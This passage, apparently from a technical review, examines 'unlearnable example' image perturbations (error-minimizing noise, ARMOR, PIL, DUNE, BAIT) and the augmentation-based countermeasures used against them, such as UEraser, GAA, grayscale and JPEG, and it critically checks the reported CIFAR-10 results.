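But with thousands of clean images, the trainer could train on those alone. Huang and colleagues reached 84.30% with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and no protected ones, close to the 85% to 91% in the table. The search would be most useful to someone with a few hundred clean images. They should use some to choose transformations and keep the rest for the final measurement. Hapuarachchi and colleagues did not test the search with so few images.

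They also tried a version that needs no search, which keeps UEraser's training procedure but replaces its transformations with rotation, resizing, flips, brightness changes and grayscale. On synthetic noise, this version reached 88.97% accuracy, compared with 91.97% for the original UEraser and 19.95% for ordinary training. Common operations can therefore work well when the network trains on the copy with the highest loss.

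### GAA: a search guided by the surrogate's loss

Dang and colleagues call their framework GAA, for gradient-based adversarial augmentation. They first train a surrogate, a ResNet-18, on the protected images until its loss is close to zero, and then freeze it. The surrogate now classifies images by their noise, so a transformation that raises its loss has probably disrupted the noise. The search adjusts the policy's parameters θ to solve

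min over θ of −L(f(T(x)), y) + 0.1 ‖φ(T(x)) − φ(x)‖² + 0.1 ‖T(x) − x‖²

where x is a protected image with label y, T is the transformation that the policy produces, f is the surrogate and L its classification loss. The minus sign means that the search raises the loss. A transformation could also do that by destroying the object in the image, which the other two terms are meant to prevent. φ(x) stands for features from a middle layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, so the second term penalises changes in what the image seems to show. The third penalises changes to pixel values.

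The pixel penalty may hinder the search. Removing the noise itself incurs almost no penalty, since it changes each colour value by at most 8 levels, but the large colour changes that make UEraser effective are penalised heavily.

GAA can choose from up to 18 operations, which are AutoAugment's 16 plus blur and grayscale. A policy consists of several sub-policies with three stages each. During the search, every stage applies all the operations to the image and takes a weighted average of the results. The weights are softmax(w/η), where w holds the operations' scores and η is a temperature. If three operations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5.

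Averaging lets the algorithm compute how a small change in each score would affect the loss, so it can improve the scores by gradient ascent. Some operations, such as posterizing, change the image in jumps and have no useful gradient, so the algorithm substitutes an approximate one. The search takes 10 epochs on 5,000 protected images.

When the final network trains, each stage draws a single operation at random, using the learned weights as probabilities. In ordinary training with this policy, the network fitted its training images well, but clean test accuracy stayed near 25%. Dang and colleagues found that many of the transformations left the shortcut usable. The averaging during the search may be partly responsible. Sheared, shifted and recoloured copies of a noise pattern partly cancel when averaged, which can raise the surrogate's loss, but this cancellation disappears once the policy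 applies one operation at a time.

Dang and colleagues then adopted UEraser's schedule, which trains for 50 epochs on the highest-loss copies and then 150 on single draws. Accuracy on error-minimizing noise rose to 80.0%. With UEraser's own transformations, the same schedule added only 2.6 points, because they usually disrupt this noise anyway. Single draws had failed when used from the start, but they did not undo the progress of the first 50 epochs, possibly because a network that already recognises the content is unlikely to switch to relying on the noise.

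The search needs no clean images, which is its main advantage over the greedy method. But Dang and colleagues changed the schedule after seeing low accuracy on clean images. A trainer without clean images would have seen only the high training accuracy.

### A missing operation

Dang and colleagues also used the surrogate's loss to decide which operations to include. They compared four sets, with two or three stages per sub-policy, and averaged the loss over four trials of each combination. For error-minimizing noise, the best set had 17 operations and left out grayscale.

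This is odd, because training on grayscale images restores about 90% accuracy on this noise without any other countermeasure. Apart from the effect of the penalties, a perfect search over all 18 operations would do at least as well as one over the 17 in the winning set, since it could give grayscale a weight of zero. Dang and colleagues suspect that errors in the approximate gradients build up over the search.

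The choice also shows that the surrogate's loss is a limited guide. It measures how poorly a network that relies on the noise classifies a transformed image, but not how much a new network could learn from that image. The four sets also omit ChannelShuffle, the operation that contributes most to UEraser's accuracy on error-minimizing noise.

### Gradient search compared with random sampling

To test how much the gradients help, Dang and colleagues compared GAA with random sampling from the same kind of search space, using the same training schedule. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They searched GAA's policy on error-minimizing noise and applied it unchanged to the other datasets.

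| Training data | GAA | Random sampling | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.57% | 94.78% | 91.93% |
| Error-minimizing | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| AR | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| SEP | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| TAP | 80.0% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |

On error-minimizing noise, gradient guidance gave GAA a 2.7-point advantage over random sampling on one network but made almost no difference on the other two. GAA and random sampling reached 83.09% and 83.21% on ResNet-50, and 76.91% and 76.78% on MobileNet-V2. Dang and colleagues used the four repeated trials only to choose the operations, and they report each accuracy as a single number with no spread. They conclude that gradient guidance causes the improvement, but for this noise random sampling provides nearly all of it.

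The entries for error-minimizing noise and TAP are identical for GAA and again for random sampling. They also match for random sampling on MobileNet-V2, at 76.78%. Separate training runs on different data would almost never agree to a hundredth of a point three times, so some of these numbers are probably copying errors. The TAP results are more doubtful, because the abstract also gives 80.0% and 77.29% for error-minimizing noise.

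The case for gradients is stronger on NTGA. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search on NTGA data, GAA beat random sampling on every network:

| Network, NTGA data | Random sampling | GAA, searched on NTGA | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.28% | 85.88% | 90.21% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.27% | 86.68% | 90.75% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 66.45% | 83.28% | 88.83% |

This comparison has a flaw too. GAA had 18 operations here, including grayscale, but only 17 when it used the policy from error-minimizing noise. The random-sampling results for NTGA are the same in both comparisons on all three networks, so random sampling must have had a different set of operations from GAA in at least one comparison. If random sampling lacked grayscale here, that could explain some of GAA's lead, since grayscale alone restores NTGA accuracy to about 70%.

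The learned policy transfers well between networks. Dang and colleagues searched for it with a ResNet-18 surrogate, and accuracy on error-minimizing noise was 80.0% on ResNet-18, 83.09% on ResNet-50 and 76.91% on MobileNet-V2. On autoregressive noise, accuracy was only between 17% and 23% on all three. A trainer could therefore search with one network and train another, but would have to repeat the search if the noise were different.

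UEraser had the best result in 16 of the 18 combinations of noise and network, without any search. Both methods trained for 200 epochs, so GAA saved no training time, and its surrogate and policy search took additional time.

### UEraser's results in the 2026 tests

Dang and colleagues ran UEraser with the *APBench* code but with their own training settings. The table compares their results with those UEraser's developers reported in the two versions of *Learning the Unlearnable* and in *APBench*, which used the slower UEraser-Max.

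| Noise | Developers' papers, 2023 | Developers' benchmark, UEraser-Max | Dang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 93.38% | 93.61% | 83.88% |
| AR | 93.16%, later 88.64% | 90.12% | 89.36% |
| NTGA | 84.41% | 86.78% | 90.21% |
| TAP | 84.17% | 79.05% | 88.39% |
| DeepConfuse | – | 92.17% | 89.66% |

The 2026 accuracy is about ten points lower on error-minimizing noise but higher on NTGA and TAP. A generally weaker training setup would have lowered accuracy on all of them, so the copies of the noise probably differ as well. Two outside tests from 2023 also found about 86% on error-minimizing noise, so the developers' 93% looks hard to reproduce. The result on TAP is less settled because one of those tests got only 51.13%.

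Dang and colleagues say the order of UEraser's transformations has a large effect. They report 83.88% for the best order, which starts with ChannelShuffle, and 69.24% for a poor one, PlasmaTransform followed by ChannelShuffle. But the poor version also leaves out TrivialAugment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The 69.24% may come from *Learning the Unlearnable*, which reports the same figure for a different pair, TrivialAugment and ChannelShuffle.

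Shuffling the colour channels before or after the other transformations should make little difference. Rotating an image or inverting its colours treats the three channels alike, so either order gives the same picture. The order matters only for operations that mix the channels, such as changing the saturation.

### Does linear separability explain the failed transfers?

Dang and colleagues think that GAA's policy transfers to noises structured like error-minimizing noise, and they measure this similarity by linear separability. They describe error-minimizing noise and TAP as strongly separable, NTGA as less so and autoregressive noise as not separable. GAA's accuracy follows the same order, with 80.0% on both error-minimizing noise and TAP, 54.95% on NTGA and 22.10% on autoregressive noise.

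However, raw accuracy is a poor measure of transfer because some noises resist these operations no matter how the trainer chooses them. Random sampling, for example, reached only 48.01% accuracy on autoregressive noise. GAA's lead over random sampling is a better measure, and the table lists it alongside the published tests of separability. Yu et al. and Sandoval-Segura et al. fitted linear models to the noise alone. Sandoval-Segura et al. also fitted them to whole protected images, as did Hapuarachchi and Xiong in 2026.

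| Noise | GAA minus random sampling | Linear fit to noise alone | Fit to images, 2023 | Fit to images, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | +7.3 points | – | – | – |
| Error-minimizing | +2.7 | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| TAP | +2.7 (doubtful) | 100% | 62.40% | – |
| DeepConfuse | −20.1 | 100% | – | 98.99% |
| NTGA | −25.3 | 100% | 31.48% | 99.79% |
| AR | −25.9 | 39.58% | 53.97% | 48.75% |

None of these measures supports the explanation. NTGA noise is as separable as error-minimizing noise when tested alone, yet the policy did as badly on it, relative to random sampling, as on autoregressive noise. The two studies of whole images disagree completely about NTGA, and neither puts it between TAP and autoregressive noise. Yu and colleagues had already found in 2021 that DeepConfuse is fully separable, though Dang and colleagues say its separability is unknown. The policy still did 20 points worse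 than random sampling on DeepConfuse.

A simpler explanation is that the search narrows the policy by favouring the operations that most confuse a surrogate trained on error-minimizing noise, so the final network is trained with fewer of the others. This is harmless if the new noise is vulnerable to the same operations, as SEP may be, but two equally separable noises can still differ in colour, scale and texture. Repeating the search on autoregressive noise would show how much of the 22.10% comes from this narrowing and how much from a lack of suitable operations, but Dang and colleagues repeated it only for NTGA.

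## Noise designed to survive augmentation

The data owner can also search for noise that keeps working after the trainer transforms the images. The usual approach is to optimise the noise through transformations that the trainer might use, as Qin and colleagues did to test UEraser. The owner has to calculate how each pixel of the noise affects the loss after a transformation, so the transformation must be differentiable or have a differentiable approximation. The owner also has to guess which transformations the trainer will use.

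### Averaging over random transformations

REM already did this in 2022 for crops and flips. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, explain that its algorithm draws several of these mild transformations and averages the gradients:

g = (1/K) Σ ∇L(f(Tₖ(x + δ)), y)

Here Tₖ is one of the K transformations, and each ∇ measures how the loss changes with the noise δ. Suppose that raising the noise at one pixel changes the loss by −4, −1 and +2 under three crops. The average is −1, so the algorithm raises the noise there, even though this makes the noise worse under the third crop.

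The averaging protects the noise only against the kinds of transformation the owner samples. Crops and flips don't change colours, and training on grayscale images restored accuracy on REM to as much as 93%.

Wang, Zhu and Gao used much stronger transformations from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar features. Contrastive learning needs no labels until a final step, so a trainer could use it to get around noise that relies on labels. A ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, reached 89.0% accuracy when its training data contained error-minimizing noise, close to the 91.3% it reached with clean data.

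Augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) is a version of error-minimizing noise that applies a new random mix of resized crops, flips, colour jitter and grayscale at every step of the optimisation. It lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 52.4%. Most of the drop came from grayscale. With resized crops, colour jitter and grayscale all turned off, accuracy was 83.5%. Grayscale alone lowered it to 58.7% and colour jitter alone to 79.4%, while resized crops alone raised it to 88.7%. Grayscale presumably forces the optimisation to find patterns that don't depend on colour, and the resulting noise has more fine detail than ordinary error-minimizing noise.

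The change also affected which countermeasures work in ordinary supervised training. The table includes TAP and a version of TAP made with the same augmentations.

| Countermeasure | AUE | Augmented TAP | Ordinary TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Grayscale | 18.2% | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| UEraser | 63.2% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| UEraser-Max | 72.8% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 81.6% | 81.0% |
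| JPEG | 84.9% | 84.3% | 84.6% |

Grayscale almost completely undoes ordinary error-minimizing noise but has no effect on AUE. UEraser also does much worse on AUE than on the ordinary noise, where various groups measured 84% to 93% accuracy. JPEG works at least as well on AUE as on the ordinary noise, probably because it removes fine detail more easily than smooth colour patches. TAP was already a fine texture that grayscale couldn't remove, so using augmentations to generate it made little difference. Wang, Zhu and Gao didn't test mixing or learned augmentation policies in supervised training.

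### ARMOR

*ARMOR* is an attempt to make noise that survives learned policies, mainly DeepAA. Its objective is

min over θ of the average over i of [ min over δᵢ of L(f(A(xᵢ + δᵢ, p); θ), yᵢ) ]

where A applies the augmentation p to the protected image. As with error-minimizing noise, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains the surrogate on ten batches of augmented protected images, then improves the noise in ten steps. Gong and colleagues changed three parts of this procedure: the surrogate, the choice of augmentation and the step size.

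The surrogate is a ResNet-18 with a "non-local" module added to its first two residual blocks. A convolution computes each feature from a small neighbourhood, whereas the module draws on the whole image:

bᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ exp(φ(aᵢ)ᵀψ(aⱼ)) W aⱼ

Here aⱼ holds the features at position j, C is a normalising factor, and φ, ψ and W are learned linear functions. Each position takes in more information from positions whose features match its own. Gong and colleagues reason that augmentation makes a network rely on larger areas of the image, so a surrogate that already does this should better approximate the trainer's network.

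The algorithm chooses one operation for each class in every round, using a second ResNet-18 that has had ten epochs of training on clean data:

1. Update this network on ten batches of protected images.
2. Draw two batches of protected images from the class, and compute the average gradient of the loss on the first.
3. Apply each of 18 operations to the second batch and compute the gradient again.
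4. Keep the operation whose gradient has the highest cosine similarity to the gradient from the first batch.

This rule comes from DeepAA, but it may suit the owner badly. It favours operations that change the gradient little, and the noise probably already survives those. One of the 18 operations leaves the image unchanged. REM does the opposite and optimises the noise against the pixel changes that harm it most. *ARMOR* doesn't compare its rule with picking an operation at random or picking the most harmful one, so it isn't clear whether the rule helps.

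The step size shrinks when the gradients are large:

αₜ = γ ÷ (c + √(Σᵢ nᵢ,ₜ)), with nᵢ,ₜ = βnᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)‖∇L(xᵢ,ₜ₋₁, yᵢ)‖²

The quantity nᵢ,ₜ is a running average of the squared gradient for image i, and β, γ and c are constants whose values the paper doesn't give. According to the text, images with larger gradients get smaller steps, but the formula sums over all images, so every image gets the same step.

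### How well ARMOR's noise holds up

These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | Share recovered | Mini-ImageNet | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.85% | – | 3.72% | – |
| Feature distillation | 16.13% | 4% | 11.10% | 10% |
| PuzzleMix | 17.93% | 6% | 5.02% | 2% |
| Mixup | 21.15% | 10% | 5.42% | 2% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 22.91% | 12% | 13.77% | 14% |
| DeepAA | 28.84% | 20% | 11.69% | 11% |

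With DeepAA, the same network reached 56.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise and 43.25% with REM. The other four networks scored between 28% and 31% on the new noise. Two other tables in the paper give 30.84% for ResNet-18, so the last digits aren't reliable. Making the new noise took 2.4 hours, compared with 40.5 for REM. The advantage over REM is much smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with DeepAA was 25.10% on the new noise and 27.07% on REM.

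Gong and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Noise, CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 | No augmentation | DeepAA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error-minimizing | 25.08% | 56.05% |
| Optimised through augmentations | 18.98% | 42.24% |
| With the non-local module | 15.43% | 41.92% |
| With the adaptive step size as well | 12.85% | 28.84% |

Optimising through augmentations lowered DeepAA's accuracy by 14 points, to about the same level as REM. The adaptive step size lowered it by another 13 points, and by 11 to 13 on the other networks. The non-local module made almost no difference here, though it lowered accuracy by almost nine points for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The step size has nothing to do with augmentation, so it might improve ordinary error-minimizing noise just as much. The paper doesn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the final result comes from optimising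 through augmentations and how much from better optimisation in general.

The face results are much weaker than they first appear. The main comparison lists 23.10% accuracy with DeepAA, compared with 42.63% for error-minimizing noise and 36.86% for REM, but the 23.10% comes from a budget of 16/255 instead of the usual 8/255:

| Budget | Accuracy on faces with DeepAA |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 95.60% |
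| 8/255 | 70.68% |
| 12/255 | 55.56% |
| 16/255 | 23.10% |

Gong and colleagues say they chose the larger budget of 16/255 because a network can easily tell different people's faces apart, so the noise has to be stronger. They don't indicate whether the older noises also got the larger budget. If the older noises stayed at 8/255, then error-minimizing noise protected faces far better than the new noise did at the same budget, with 42.63% accuracy compared with 70.68%. If they also had 16/255, the new noise protected faces better by about 20 points.

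*ARMOR* tests neither UEraser nor image shortcut squeezing, although both had been public since early 2023. The feature distillation result is weak evidence about JPEG at quality 10, which removes far more. The adversarial training tests that state a radius use only 1 or 2 levels. At 2 levels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 34.38%, slightly higher than the 31.47% for REM.

### Optimising through JPEG

JPEG compression is a natural transformation to include, since it defeats so many noises. Its rounding step has no useful gradient, but smooth approximations exist. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one at quality 75. The noise is class-wise, so an owner can send authorised users one pattern per class to subtract. A ResNet-18 trained on the restored CIFAR-10 images reached 94.43% accuracy, almost the same as one trained on the originals. The images also carry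 a watermark, in case somebody leaks the restored versions.

They describe their objective as minimising the mutual information between the images and the surrogate's predictions. The formula instead lowers the entropy of the prediction for each image, which makes the surrogate more confident. A surrogate that labels every cat and dog correctly with complete certainty has zero entropy for each image, but its predictions depend entirely on the image, so the mutual information is still high. In practice, the method probably works much like error-minimizing noise.

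With a budget of only 4/255, the noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to about 10%. These are the results when the trainer compresses the images:

| Noise | Trainer's JPEG quality | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made without JPEG | 75 | 69.24% |
| Made with JPEG at quality 75 | 75 | 35.25% |
| Made with JPEG at quality 75 | 85 | 44.42% |

Including JPEG compression in the noise's optimisation halved the trainer's accuracy when the trainer also compressed at quality 75. The gentler setting of 85 recovered more accuracy than 75 did, although stronger compression usually removes more noise. The noise may have adapted to the exact rounding steps of quality 75, but the trainer can choose another quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues didn't test quality 10.

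Other augmentations had little effect. Accuracy was 12.88% with Mixup, 11.04% with CutMix, 10.52% with Cutout and 15.54% with adversarial augmentation, the approach behind UEraser. Mixup and CutMix are weak tests of class-wise noise, though, because blending leaves the link between the pattern and the label intact. In the same tests, accuracy with Mixup was only 18.14% on an ordinary error-minimizing noise with the same small budget. The paper doesn't report results for grayscale or orthogonal projection, the linear filter that restored about 90% accuracy on class-wise error-minimizing noise.

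### Patterns simple enough to survive

An owner can also look for a pattern that stays usable after most transformations, without modeling the ones the trainer applies. Autoregressive noise, from 2022, is an early example. A small filter can detect it in any part of the image, so much of the pattern remains when the trainer crops the image or covers part of it.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, from January 2026, uses an even simpler model. Liu and colleagues train a linear classifier w on clean images, then choose each perturbation to minimise

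0.9 × CE(w(δ), y) + 0.1 × KL(w(x − δ), uniform)

and publish x − δ. The first term is the usual classification loss on the noise alone, so it makes the classifier read δ as the image's true class. The second pushes the classifier's prediction for the published image towards equal probabilities for every class.

The classifier is linear, so its scores for the published image are its scores for x minus its scores for δ. Suppose it gives a cat photo scores of 2 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". If δ also has scores of 2, 0 and 0, the published image scores 0 for every class, and the classifier can't tell what it shows. The first term pushes the scores for δ further, perhaps to 5, 0 and 0. The published image then scores −3 for "cat", so the classifier ranks "cat" last. A network trained on such images can learn to associate the particular pattern that lowers the "cat" score with the label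 "cat".

Nine tenths of the objective doesn't involve the image x, so perturbations within a class are probably very similar. That would make this noise close to class-wise and help explain why it survives mixing. The similarity might also make the noise vulnerable to orthogonal projection, which the main experiments don't include.

The table gives results from Liu and colleagues for their noise (PIL) and for three older types of noise that resist many augmentations. Each augmentation was used in addition to crops and flips.

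| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean data | AR | Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | SEP | PIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 91.45% | 17.57% | 23.92% | 8.94% | 12.87% |
| Rotation | 92.05% | 11.31% | 23.67% | 19.68% | 18.15% |
| Change of perspective | 93.38% | 13.40% | 25.28% | 23.70% | 19.30% |
| Grayscale | 88.84% | 38.38% | 82.79% | 9.61% | 17.01% |
| Shuffled colour channels | 91.99% | 14.25% | 73.04% | 9.80% | 10.88% |
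| Cutout | 92.71% | 10.57% | 23.74% | 9.74% | 14.62% |
| CutMix | 93.49% | 14.05% | 21.11% | 12.02% | 10.79% |
| Mixup | 93.87% | 15.87% | 26.41% | 10.48% | 11.05% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.99% | 53.53% | 26.17% | 12.18% | 35.26% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 87.87% | 86.53% | 34.72% | 83.08% | 50.87% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 83.90% | 83.35% | 79.34% | 82.43% | 76.71% |

No augmentation in the table raised accuracy on PIL above 20%. SEP resisted augmentation about as well, but took 26,780 seconds to generate, compared with 41 for PIL. Autoregressive noise resists every augmentation except grayscale, which raises accuracy slightly, and JPEG compression. Even very mild compression, at quality 90, raised accuracy to 53.53%, presumably because rounding breaks the exact relation between neighbouring pixels.

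JPEG compression at quality 10 defeated all four noises, recovering 81% of the accuracy lost to PIL. SEP held up best at quality 90, but at quality 50 PIL held up better than SEP and autoregressive noise, with accuracy of only 50.87% compared with more than 80% for the other two. A trainer facing PIL therefore has to use strong compression, which lowers accuracy on clean images by more than seven points. The synthetic noise resisted moderate compression better than PIL, but converting images to grayscale or shuffling their channels undid it. The main experiments on PIL don't cover learned policies, PuzzleMix or UEraser.

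### Noise in both texture and colour

Grayscale removes colour patterns and JPEG removes fine textures, so a data owner could use both kinds of pattern at once. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a noise called DUNE.

The texture part, which resembles TAP, moves each image towards the wrong class three places further along the list of classes, within a budget of 8/255. The gradients are averages over five versions of a ResNet-18, saved at different points in its training. The colour part adds a separate constant to each of the red, green and blue channels. All images of a class get the same three constants, so each class has its own slight tint. Particle swarm optimisation finds the constants by trying many combinations and moving towards the best ones.

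The search penalises constants that change the image too much on three measures of similarity, but the tint can exceed the usual limit of 8/255. One measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where the penalty starts below 20 decibels. At 20 decibels, the typical change is 255 ÷ 10 = 25.5 levels, more than three times the usual limit. DUNE's results are therefore not directly comparable with those of noises that keep every pixel within 8 levels.

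Tests on CIFAR-10 with each part alone show how the two combine:

| Noise | Grayscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only, one model | 18.68% | 80.66% | 78.91% |
| Tint only, one model | 70.93% | 47.25% | 42.47% |
| Both, one model | 17.99% | 42.54% | 40.70% |
| Both, five models | 11.85% | 31.18% | 24.41% |

With both parts in the image, the network can rely on whichever one the trainer's filter leaves intact. On CIFAR-10, UEraser reached only 19.55% accuracy on DUNE, compared with 82.08% on error-minimizing noise in the same tests. But on 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 49.22% on DUNE, about the same as on the four older noises in that comparison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test mixing or learned policies.

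The DUNE paper also considers a trainer who knows how the noise works. Random tints and random noise left accuracy below 30%, but normalising the colour channels of each image and then applying JPEG raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 13% to 67.97%. Normalising subtracts each channel's average, which cancels any constant tint, and JPEG can then round away the texture. The paper counts this as a success for DUNE because the six older noises allowed about 80% under the same treatment, but the increase is still large for two filters that take little compute.

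### Gaps in the tests

Wang, Zhu and Gao suggest judging protection by the worst case, the highest accuracy any of the trainer's methods achieves. The table lists CIFAR-10 results for the newer noises. A dash means the paper's main experiments don't include the method.

| Noise | Mixup | DeepAA | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | – | – | 18.2% | 84.9% | 63.2% |
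| *ARMOR* | 21.15% | 28.84% | – | – | – |
| PIL | 11.05% | – | 17.01% | 76.71% | – |
| DUNE | – | – | 10.18% | 28.88% | 19.55% |
| Reversible | 12.88% | – | – | 35.25% (quality 75) | 15.54% |

*ARMOR*'s worst case looks excellent, but three of the five columns in its row are empty. AUE might have looked equally strong if its designers had tested only grayscale. Gong and colleagues planned to release their code on publication, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang, Zhang and colleagues include *ARMOR* in their comparisons. Only *ARMOR* has a result for DeepAA, so nobody in this group has checked whether a long learned sequence of transformations would defeat PIL or DUNE.

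### The trainer moves last

Even a complete set of tests would cover only the methods that exist when the owner publishes the images. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued this in 2021 in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. An owner perturbs a photo once, and the perturbation has to work against every later model, including models built to defeat it. A trainer who has saved the photo can wait for better methods. The researchers tested two tools for protecting face photos, Fawkes and LowKey, and found that newer recognition models could overcome the perturbations without any special effort. A trainer with access to a tool could also use it to make perturbed examples and train a model to resist them.

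"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" concludes that there can be no real arms race, because owners can't update photos that somebody has already copied. New noise protects only new photos. Error-minimizing noise appeared in January 2021, and Berns had restored 90% accuracy by that June by converting the images to grayscale. AUE withstands grayscale, but it doesn't help anyone who already published images with the older noise.

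Liu and colleagues accept part of this argument. Because protected images still have to look normal to people, they expect that models will always find ways to learn from them. They argue that the noise succeeds if it makes training require much more computation and keeps accuracy below normal. Adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 gave 83.36% on PIL, eight points below ordinary training on clean data. Adversarial training itself accounts for five of those points, since it reached 86.41% on clean images, and the noise accounts for the other three.

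How convincing this is depends on what the owner wants. A photographer who wants companies to buy a licence may be satisfied if using the images without one is slow and gives a worse product. Someone who doesn't want a face recognition system to identify them gains much less, since a system with 83% accuracy would still identify them most of the time. The burden on the trainer can also be small. UEraser roughly doubles training time and lowers accuracy on clean images by about one point, and a trainer who already uses strong augmentation loses no additional time or accuracy.

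Trainers who start from a pretrained model may not need a countermeasure. *When Priors Backfire*, from March 2026, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The model reached 84.10% accuracy when fine-tuned on clean data, 74.46% on data with REM and 61.82% on data with error-minimizing noise. The pretrained network already has features for recognising objects, so it can link those to the labels instead of relying on the noise. When the researchers replaced its layers one by one with untrained ones, accuracy on protected data fell steadily.

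They then designed a noise for this case, called BAIT. To optimise it, they add the noise for one class to images of another, such as dog noise to a cat photo, and adjust the noise until a pretrained surrogate classifies the photo as a dog. The resulting noise overrides the content that the surrogate recognises. BAIT lowered the fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, but owners can only use it on images they haven't published yet.
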